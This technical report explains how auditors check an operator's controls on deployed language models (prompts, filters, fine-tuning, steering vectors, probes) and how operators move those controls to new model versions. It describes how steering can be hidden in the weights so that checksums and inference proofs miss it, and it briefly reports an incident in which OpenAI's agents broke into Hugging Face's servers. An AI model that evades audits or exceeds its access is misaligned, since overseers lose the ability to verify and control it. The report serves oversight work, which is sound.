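A log helps an operator that wants to find out what happened. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a firm hired by a customer, also has to allow for a log that is wrong or incomplete. The auditor has three questions to answer:

- Identity: is the control that the operator declared the one that is running?
- Effect: does that control do what the operator claims?
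- Completeness: is anything running that the operator did not declare?

An operator can run the intervention it declared and still fail checks on the intervention's effects and on undeclared instructions. For example, a shop might run exactly the vector it declared to reduce sycophancy, but the vector might also make the assistant contradict customers who are right. The system prompt might also contain an undeclared line that discourages refunds.

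| Control | Identity | Effect | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Compare the declared text with what the model received | Test with and without the prompt | Replay requests with only the declared text |
| Output filter | Check the version and threshold, and send text that it should block | Measure missed cases and false refusals | Compare the model's raw answers with those that users received |
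| Fine-tuning | Check the checksum of the adapter or weights | Test against the original model | Compare the weights with the original, and look for behaviour that the training data doesn't explain |
| Steering | Check the vector's checksum, layer, strength and token positions | Test at several strengths | Inspect the serving code as well as the weights |

Auditors have the most trouble confirming that an operator has disclosed every control, because they don't know what to look for. If a hidden instruction affected one request in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including an affected request. An auditor would need to sample about 30,000 requests to raise that chance to 95%.

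### Replays and cryptographic proofs

When an operator runs an open-weight model, an auditor can check both that it is the declared model and that the operator has declared every control. The auditor downloads the original model from its publisher, adds only the declared controls, and replays a sample of logged requests on a separate machine. If the operator used batch-invariant serving and the auditor has matching hardware and software, the answers should be identical to those in the log. If they differ, the auditor has reason to look for an undeclared change. The sample should include requests that the auditor sent while posing as a customer, because an operator could edit its log or leave requests out.

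Replay doesn't work for a closed model because the auditor doesn't have the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that uses a cryptographic proof instead. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights. For each reply, it can then generate a proof that reveals nothing about the weights. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof, and the check fails if the reply came from a different model.

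The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds without a GPU. An auditor could check 1,000 requests in just under five hours. Generating the proofs takes roughly 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving. A provider could reduce this by proving only requests that the auditor picks afterwards. At one request in 1,000, the extra GPU time would be under 10%.

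FlashProve isn't ready for commercial use. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It also proves the output of a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic and no random sampling, whereas providers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the integer model's top choice at every token. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer version or accept a looser check that proves less.

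Even without these limits, a proof would cover only the step from the prompt to the model's reply, so an output filter could replace the reply afterwards. A steering vector that runs as separate code should make the proof fail, because the steered model no longer computes what the committed weights compute. But a provider could build the vector into the weights before committing to them, and the proof would pass.

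### Steering built into the weights

Building a constant vector into the weights takes one line of algebra. Suppose a feed-forward block ends by computing Wx + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a bias, and adds the result to the residual stream h. Steering after that block gives

h + (Wx + b) + λv = h + Wx + (b + λv)

Replacing the stored bias b with b + λv has the same effect on every token as running the steering code. Some models have no bias at that point, so the operator would have to add one, and an auditor could see the new bias in the file's structure.

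Projection changes a matrix instead. Let I be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let ddᵀ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢdⱼ. Then

(I − ddᵀ)h = h − (h·d)d

which is projection. Applying it to a block's output Wx gives (I − ddᵀ)Wx, so replacing W with W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W has the same result. Here is an example with d = (0.6, 0.8):

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
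| Original matrix W, by rows | (1, 0), (2, 1) |
| Output for x = (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Component of the output along d | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 |
| Output after projection | (1, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Edited matrix W′, by rows | (−0.32, −0.48), (0.24, 0.36) |
| Output of W′ for x = (1, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

An operator can edit the token embedding table in the same way, along with every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream. The stream then has no component along d, because none of the terms added to it has one. Apart from rounding, the edited model computes the same outputs as a model that runs code to remove the component along d after every write.

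Capping, gates, strengths that vary by request and vectors that act only on some tokens can't be moved into the weights this way. They need code at run time, because a constant stored in the weights acts on every token of every request. The categories still overlap widely. Heyman and Vandeputte cite work by Dherin and colleagues (2025) that represents the effects of prompts, steering and light fine-tuning as low-rank updates, which change the weights along only a few directions.

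A checksum of the weights can mislead an auditor. If the shop uses separate code to project a direction out of the activations, the weights still match the public release, and an auditor who checks only that file will conclude that the model is unmodified. If the shop edits the weights instead, the checksum no longer matches, but the mismatch doesn't show whether the shop removed one direction or retrained the whole model. And if the shop declares the edited file as its "fine-tuned model", the file will match its declared checksum, but the match won't reveal that a direction was removed.

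An auditor with the weights can also look for edits to them. In the example, every output of W′ is a multiple of (−0.8, 0.6), so the edited matrix can't write along d. A direction that none of the model's matrices can write along would be strong evidence of projection. An altered bias looks like any other bias, so the auditor has to subtract the original from it to find the change.

Disclosure rules should cover both edited weights and steering code that runs with the model, because a rule limited to one would miss the other. They should require operators to disclose every difference from a named original model and explain how they made it. Checksums should cover the serving code and its configuration as well as the weights.

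### What a prompt and a vector reveal

Anyone can read a prompt. If a shop's system prompt tells the model to discourage refunds, a regulator needs no technical training to object. A steering vector is a list of thousands of numbers, and reading them reveals almost nothing about how the vector changes the model's behavior.

But reading a prompt shows only what the operator asked for. The shop's ban on medical advice, for example, may not stop the assistant from answering the question about nut oil, so the auditor has to test it.

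A steering vector is easier to measure than a prompt. It is the same on every request, and the size of the change it makes to the activations is the steering strength times the vector's length. An auditor can halve or double that change and measure how behaviour responds, but has no equally simple way to scale the strength of a prompt.

An auditor can be much less certain that a steering vector's label is accurate than of how strongly the vector was applied. Heyman and Vandeputte describe a steering vector only as one whose presence correlates with a higher likelihood of the target attribute. Suppose every sycophantic answer in the shop's contrast set began by agreeing with the customer, and every honest one began by disagreeing. Subtracting the average activations would give a direction for agreement in general. Steering away from it would make the assistant contradict customers who were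 right, as the vector did in the shop's release test.

The label "sycophancy" is a hypothesis about what differed between the two groups of examples. The vector is also a proxy, even though it acts directly on activations. An auditor should ask for the contrast set, look for other differences between the groups, and test requests where the competing explanations predict different answers. Here, the tests should include customers who state the returns period correctly.

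### Training data with hidden effects

Reading fine-tuning data isn't enough to find out what a model will learn from it. Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a preference from another model's output even though that output never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues traced most of this effect to a single steering vector.

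They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to cats, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these examples. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was. To compare what the prompt did to the teacher with what training did to the student, they computed

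teacher vector = mean activation with the cat prompt − mean activation with a neutral prompt

student vector = mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before

During training, the student's activations shifted increasingly in the direction of the teacher vector. A student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed little of this shift, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Removing the teacher vector while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the effect. Steering with that vector could also replace the cat prompt. Undoing the student's change along the student vector removed more than half of the trait behaviour.

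A steering vector has some effects related to its meaning and others specific to one model. The cat vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers learns a similar vector, which also makes it favour cats. The numbers aren't linked to cats in an unrelated model, so the preference doesn't reliably transfer.

Blank and colleagues found the effect when they trained small adapters with Adam, a common training algorithm, but not with full fine-tuning. It was also much weaker in a Gemma model than in a Qwen model. But many operators fine-tune with adapters, and the effect also appeared with code and paraphrased text.

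An auditor should therefore ask which model wrote the training examples, and under what prompt or steering. Comparing activations could also serve as an audit. An auditor with access to both sets of weights can compute the student vector on neutral requests, add it to the original model and see what changes. A surprising preference would be a reason to investigate, even if every training example looks harmless.

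### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders translate activations into English. According to The Decoder, one module turns an activation into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Anthropic trains the two modules together to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible.

These descriptions can give an auditor hypotheses they would not otherwise have. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned a user who was probably a native Russian speaker. Researchers suspected that the training data paired English prompts with foreign-language answers, and later found such data. In a test where AI agents investigated a deliberately miscalibrated model without access to its training data, agents with these descriptions identified the cause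 in 12% of runs, while agents that relied on conversation or sparse autoencoders almost never did.

But a fluent description may be confabulated, with plausible but false details. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't directly penalize a false detail if the second module can still recover the activation. General topics in the descriptions were right about 64% of the time, and specific quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. The method also reads only one layer at a time and needs a lot of computation.

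An auditor should treat such a description as a lead that needs other evidence, as Anthropic's researchers did when they looked for the Russian training data. A description that mentions deception isn't enough to conclude that the model deceived anyone.

### Access inside laboratories

An auditor who can only send text to a model and read its replies has black-box access. This needs little cooperation from the provider and lets the auditor measure the combined effect of everything running, including undeclared controls. But the auditor can't switch off one control, compare weights or read activations, so black-box access provides little evidence about whether the deployed model is the one the provider declared or whether the provider declared every control.

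Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside comes too late. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

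METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to this at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the relevant evidence because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

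Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld information. But METR can't see customer data or the model's architecture, so it is harder for it to check that nothing has been left out. It can't replay customers' requests, and it may not be able to tell whether the model contains an extra steering module.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16, 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They differ by evaluator:

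- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. They are assessing whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently.
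- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and it has a preliminary agreement to assess the company's monitors again.
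- Goodfire will analyse model internals during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It is certainly less like an audit than the other three.

OpenAI's chief executive promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

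Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, describes the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missed key details.

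ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. An auditor could use these to check whether the models OpenAI sells run undeclared controls, but that is not one of the four assignments OpenAI has announced. A business that rents a closed model therefore still has to trust the provider's account of its controls, whereas one that runs an open-weight model can let its auditor replay requests and compare the weights.

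## Moving a control to a new model version

An operator tunes and tests each control on one model. When the model changes, some controls no longer run, and those that do may have a different effect.

| Control | Does it run on the new model? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter on text | Yes | The new model writes in ways the operator didn't tune the filter for |
| System prompt | Yes | The new model interprets the same words differently |
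| Adapter or full fine-tuning update | Only if the weight matrices have the same shapes | The update no longer suits the weights around it |
| Steering vector | Only if the activations have the same length | The direction has a weaker effect, or the opposite one |
| Probe | Only if the activations have the same length | Scores shift, so the threshold is wrong |

Text filters are the easiest controls to move, but they still need to be tested again. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint moved a question-answering service off Claude 3 Haiku. One of Verint's checks looked for stock phrases such as "according to my sources", using a list the company had built from earlier versions of the service. Such a list can miss stock phrases that the earlier versions didn't use, so the operator should measure missed cases and false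 alarms again on the new model's answers.

### Prompts

Prompts written for one model can fail on its successor. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports on Tursio, a search tool that turns business questions into database queries. Its prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. For example, it left out the sorting step when a user asked how something had changed "over time". Prompts with more explicit rules raised GPT-4.1's pass rate to 100%.

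A two-point drop can matter a lot in a system that calls the model many times. Tursio makes 33 calls per question on average. If 2% of calls failed independently, about half of all questions would have at least one failed call (1 − 0.98³³ ≈ 0.49).

Verint's prompt carried over better. With the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku, the five finalist models answered an estimated 5 to 13 percentage points more questions correctly on the company's own test set. Casey and colleagues then tried to adapt the prompt to one of them, by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better. The main failures involved format. Two models couldn't reliably produce the XML that the product needs, and a third needed examples in the prompt to do so. Tursio also needs exactly structured output, so format rules are probably the first thing to test after a change of model.

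The best way to write a prompt can change too. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, gave 195 Python tasks to three pairs of older models. The table shows how much each technique changed the number of tasks solved, compared with a plain request:

| Technique and models | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | +10.2% | +2.8% |
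| Worked examples, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 | −5.5% | +2.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, Mistral-7B and Mistral-Large | +10.0% | −3.8% |

None of these changes exceeds about eight tasks, and the two Mistral models differ greatly in size, so the individual figures are weak evidence. But they are a reason for operators to test whether old prompt additions still help.

### Adapters and fine-tuning updates

An adapter consists of small matrices shaped to fit a particular model. *Heirloom* (2026) describes an upgrade in which the new model has fewer layers, a different kind of attention in three out of four layers, and a larger vocabulary with different token numbers. The old adapter can't be attached to such a model unchanged. Even an adapter that fits the new model can work less well on it. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested an old adapter on further-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and each performed worse with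 it than the original model did.

An operator can also move a full fine-tuning update by arithmetic, if the two models have the same structure:

update = old fine-tuned weights − old base weights

new fine-tuned weights ≈ new base weights + update

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the update that turned Llama 3.0 8B into a chat model and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

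| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With the update from 3.0 | Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.6% | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8% | 65.1% | 72.9% |

The update carried over instruction-following very well, but it lacked the improvements Meta had made in training the newer chat model. Lin and colleagues also moved updates between versions of two other open model families, OLMo and Tülu.

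Fine-tuning updates failed to transfer between distant versions. Lin and colleagues treated five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B as versions and fine-tuned each on maths. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K without fine-tuning and 75.5% after its own fine-tuning. It scored 77.1% with the update from the checkpoint just before it, but only 19.6% with the update from the first checkpoint.

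Even that bad update was a useful starting point for further training, after which the model scored 78.6%. *GRAFT* (2026) likewise starts from an old adapter when training on a different base model. It also describes an earlier method, Trans-LoRA, for operators who no longer have their training data. The old model and adapter act as a teacher, and the new adapter learns from synthetic examples generated from a few original ones. These results mostly concern ability, so the operator still needs to run the safety tests.

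### Steering vectors

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors that improve maths, then swapped them between related models with the same number of layers and the same activation length. They measured the result as a normalised gain:

(score with borrowed vectors − score without vectors) / (score with own vectors − score without vectors)

A value of 1 means that borrowed vectors work as well as the model's own, and a negative value means that they do harm.

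| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | No maths model |
| Maths to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | No maths model |
| Instruct to maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | No maths model |
| Maths to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | No maths model |

In 10 of the 14 transfers, the vectors lost more than half of their gain. They worked best when moved from a base model to its instruct version, which is trained to follow instructions. All these models are closely related, so vectors would probably transfer less well to a new generation trained from scratch. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that a vector can have the opposite effect in a separately trained model, although its experiments used very small models.

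Separately trained models may represent similar concepts along different directions. An operator can try to translate between them with an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix A and adds a constant c:

new model's activation ≈ A · (old model's activation) + c

To fit the map, the operator runs both models on the same ordinary text and records their activations. A steering vector v translates to Av, without the constant c, because v is the difference between two activations and subtracting one translated activation from the other cancels c. The map also works when the two models' activations have different lengths. If A has rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0, 1).

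In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used such maps to steer Google's Gemma 9B with vectors from the 2B model. They expect this to work when two models share a tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and have similar training data. In *VERS* (2026), a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters made larger Qwen3 models reason more briefly and express less doubt, at every size tested up to 235 billion. However, the steering strength had to be tuned separately for each model.

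If the operator still has the contrast set, computing a new vector is usually simpler than mapping the old one to the new model. A map is more useful when the vector took a lot of training or its contrast set is lost. Fitting the map requires activations from both models, so the operator needs to fit it, or save the old model's activations, before deleting the old model.

### Probes

Probes seem to transfer better than steering vectors. To reuse a probe, the operator maps the new model's activations into the old model's space and applies the old probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested this between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Mapped probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's performance above chance. For example,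 if the native probe had an AUC of 0.90, a mapped probe that kept 85% would have an AUC of 0.84.

Mapped steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than mapped probes did in 11 of 12 model pairs. But nine of the 12 pairs were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, so this is only a tendency.

A probe trained on one model may work on a close relative without a map between the two models' activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of the separation along the old direction, which can be enough to distinguish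 the two kinds of request.

AUC measures only ranking. If every score rose by the same amount, AUC would stay the same while the probe flagged far more requests, so the operator should set the threshold again.

Further training can quickly ruin a probe. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps, but an affine map fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases. Changing the prompt can also break a probe, even when the weights stay the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe that scored 0.77 to 0.83 under the original prompt scored 0.16 to 0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt. Padding the original prompt to the same length did similar damage. An operator who rewrites a prompt during a migration should therefore retest every probe.

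### Why the same recipe can give a different vector

Re-deriving a vector means running the same contrast set through the new model and repeating the calculation. The result depends on which activations the recipe uses. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, changed only the source of the activations and kept the construction methods, the search over layers and strengths, and the way they applied the vectors the same. The table shows the share of answers that displayed the target behaviour and stayed readable:

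| Source of the activations | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt and answer, mean of all tokens | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Prompt and answer, last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Answer alone, mean of all tokens | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

A vector taken from the last token of the prompt and answer was reasonably good on Gemma but nearly useless on Llama. The best source for the vector also differed between models, though the last token of the prompt did well on all three. Ye and colleagues suggest that activations just before an answer reflect what the model is about to do, while activations after the answer mostly reflect what it has already written.

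A new chat template can accidentally change the source. If the template adds a marker after the user's message, "the last token of the prompt" no longer refers to the same token. The operator should print the tokens that the recipe selects on both models and check that they play the same role.

### A migration procedure

The following steps apply to a steering vector, and most of them also work for prompts and adapters:

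1. Freeze the contrast set, the tests and the old system's results. Set the pass rule now.
2. Run the new model with the old prompt and no vector, to see whether it still needs steering.
3. Re-derive the vector, and retrain any probe that reads steered activations.
4. Search again for the layer and strength, using requests kept apart from the final test.
5. Compare the old and new systems on the final test and apply the pass rule.
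6. Send a small share of traffic to the new system, and keep the old one ready to take over.

The model and the prompt should not change in the same step. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls changing both at once the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change separately before combining them.

Suppose the shop replaces Llama-3.1-70B with a newer model that has 64 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers. The shop's old sycophancy vector has 8,192 numbers, so it doesn't fit, and the shop derives a new one. The old vector acted at layer 32 of 80, or 40% of the way through, so the search starts around layer 26. The old strength was −3, and activations at that layer had a typical length of 20, so steering changed them by 15% of their length. In the new model the typical length is 100, which suggests starting at −15. The shop tries five layers and four strengths on 300 requests and chooses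 layer 26 at −15.

The pass rule compares each score with the old system's. It allows for chance by taking a 90% interval around the difference, and the worse end of that interval may be at most 2 points worse than no change. For two scores p₁ and p₂, each from n requests, the margin on either side is

1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

These are the invented results, with 2,000 requests per test:

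| Test | Old system | New model, no vector | New model, −15 | New model, −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects false claims | 89% | 82% | 90% | 89% |
| Contradicts true claims | 4% | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Answers harmful requests | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Without a vector, the new model corrects too few false claims. With the vector at strength −15, it contradicts true claims 2 points more often than the old system. The margin of error is 1.1 points, so the increase could be as large as 3.1 points, and the vector fails. The shop then tries −12. Because it chose that strength after seeing the first results, it uses 2,000 fresh requests per test. The old system scores the same on these as before. The largest margin is 1.6 points, and the vector passes. With 500 requests the margin would be 3.3 points, so the vector would fail even if both systems scored 89%.

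Two versions with the same average score can still fail on different requests. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions. If the new system gets 70 requests wrong that the old one got right, and 70 right that the old one got wrong, both score 89% but 7% of outcomes have changed. The shop should read the 70 new failures before release, in case they all concern the same product.

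If a language model grades the answers, its mistakes make real differences between models look smaller. Casey and colleagues checked their grader against human judgements on the company's test set. It accepted about 90% of correct answers and 38% of wrong ones, so a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as about 5 points (10 × (0.905 − 0.375)). They corrected for this and calculated 90% intervals for the true difference. They then dropped any model whose interval included a decrease. With small test sets, this can exclude a model that is just as good as the old one. A rule with a stated tolerance, like the shop's, avoids this.

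### When the provider chooses the date

A host may change a model without telling its customers, who then may not know that they have to move their controls to a new version. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They compared the probabilities of the first output token over time and found 37 suspected changes that the hosts hadn't announced. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which also made up most of the sample. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The test can't distinguish a new model from new serving software, but it is sensitive, and operators can use it to decide when to run the full tests. It works only where the host returns token probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the OpenRouter marketplace did so.

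The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between the March and June 2023 versions. This well-known result is evidence of what can happen when an operator moves to a new version without testing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites it as a silent change, meaning one without a new version, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the original study compared explicitly different versions.

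Customers can reduce the risk by requesting a fixed, dated version of a model instead of an alias, which the provider can redirect to a newer model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" had pointed to ten releases in 19 months. Of the nine providers studied, five documented how to request a fixed version, and only two published a list of which version each alias currently pointed to. Even with a fixed version, the provider's own filters and hidden instructions may change, so customers still need to test regularly.

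Providers eventually retire fixed versions too. OpenAI gave Tursio a year's notice before retiring GPT-4-32k, but only three months for its replacement, GPT-4.5-preview. Verint has had to replace models about every 12 months across more than a dozen products.

Customers may get more time to move a control if another host still offers the old model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. But the same model can behave differently on another host, which may add a filter or store the weights at lower precision, so a customer should test it there as if it were a new version.

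Once a provider retires a closed model, customers can't go back to it. Before then, they should save the model's answers to every test and have a second model tested and ready. An operator that runs an open-weight model can keep the old weights and choose when to switch.

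## What each control costs to run and maintain

Every migration takes staff time, and an operator also pays to build each control and to run it. A simple formula adds these up:

yearly cost = set-up + updates × (rebuild + retest) + traffic × extra cost per request

Here, updates is the number of times the model changes in a year, and traffic is the number of requests. The other terms depend on the control:

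| Control | Set-up | Rebuild after an update | Retest | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Write and tune the text | Reword what the new model misreads | Release test | Processing the extra tokens |
| Output filter | Choose a filter model and a threshold | Adjust the threshold | Missed cases and false alarms | Running the filter |
| Fine-tuning | Collect examples and train | Train again | Release test | None if the adapter is merged into the weights |
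| Steering | Build a contrast set, tune the vector, add steering to the serving software | Recompute and retune the vector, adapt the software | Release test, including any probes | Slower generation |

### Prompts and filters

The usual objection to prompting is that the operator pays for the same instructions on every request. Caching has weakened this objection a lot, because hosts charge much less for tokens that the server has already processed for another request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, but $0.20 if they are cached. In OpenAI's *Pricing*, cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate. For a system prompt of 1,000 tokens and a million requests a day, the yearly cost is:

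| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2,920,000 | $73,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $730,000 | $36,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $3,650,000 | $365,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $730,000 | $73,000 |

Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for five minutes, so caching saves money once a second request reuses the prompt. At a million requests a day, about 3,500 arrive every five minutes, so the storage charge hardly matters.

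The discount applies only if the fixed text comes first. If the operator puts a customer's name and order history above the instructions, the server must reprocess the instructions for each customer. Very short prompts may not qualify either. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 caches only prompts of at least 512 tokens. A 400-token prompt on that model therefore costs nearly seven times as much per request as a cached 600-token one.

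A cached prompt still slows generation slightly, because each new token attends to it. Zhengxuan Wu, who led the work on AxBench, estimates in *On representation steering* (2025) that a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the computation per generated token in a typical 7-billion-parameter model, once the whole context reaches a few thousand tokens. Wu concludes that steering researchers shouldn't say their methods take little compute without comparing them with a prompt.

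A separate filter model costs more because the text it processes is different every time. Anthropic charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the filter reads 1,000 tokens per request and replies with one token, filtering a million requests a day costs about $367,000 a year.

### Adapters

A fine-tuning run costs little compared with the staff time needed to collect and check examples. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-4.1 training at $25 per million tokens. At that rate, three passes over 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost about $190. But OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and it will serve existing fine-tuned models only until it retires the models they are based on.

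An operator with one adapter can merge it into the weights, after which it adds no work per request. Merging doesn't work when each customer has a different adapter, because requests in the same batch need different weights. In *PreFT*, Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) applied adapters only while the model read the prompt. With 512 adapters on Llama 3.1 70B, this gave 1.9 times the throughput of ordinary adapters. On an 8-billion-parameter model with up to 32 adapters, one version of the method ran almost as fast as the model without adapters, so ordinary adapters must have cut throughput roughly in half. The prompt-only adapters fitted their training task slightly less well, and serving them required a modified copy of vLLM.

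### Delay and preparation for steering

Adding a fixed vector takes almost no arithmetic. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, timed three kinds of steering on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, running one request at a time. The table gives times relative to the same model without steering:

| Method | Reading the prompt | Each generated token |
|---|---|---|
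| Fixed vector (difference of means) | About 1.00 | About 1.00 |
| Hypernetwork | 3.20 to 3.54 | About 1.00 |
| Flow-based steering | 1.57 to 1.64 | 1.39 to 1.52 |

The hypernetwork is a second network that produces a vector from a description of the concept. Flow-based steering moves each activation in three small steps and recalculates the direction before each one, so it runs a trained block three times per token. Jin and colleagues expect better code to reduce the extra time per token to between 18% and 30%.

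Even a fixed steering vector can noticeably slow a busy server. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, steered one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model inside vLLM while it handled many requests at once. Throughput fell by 10% for short outputs and 4% for long ones. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, built steering more deeply into vLLM and measured a slowdown of 1.2% for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The slowdown is therefore negligible with the best software, but operators should measure it on their own systems.

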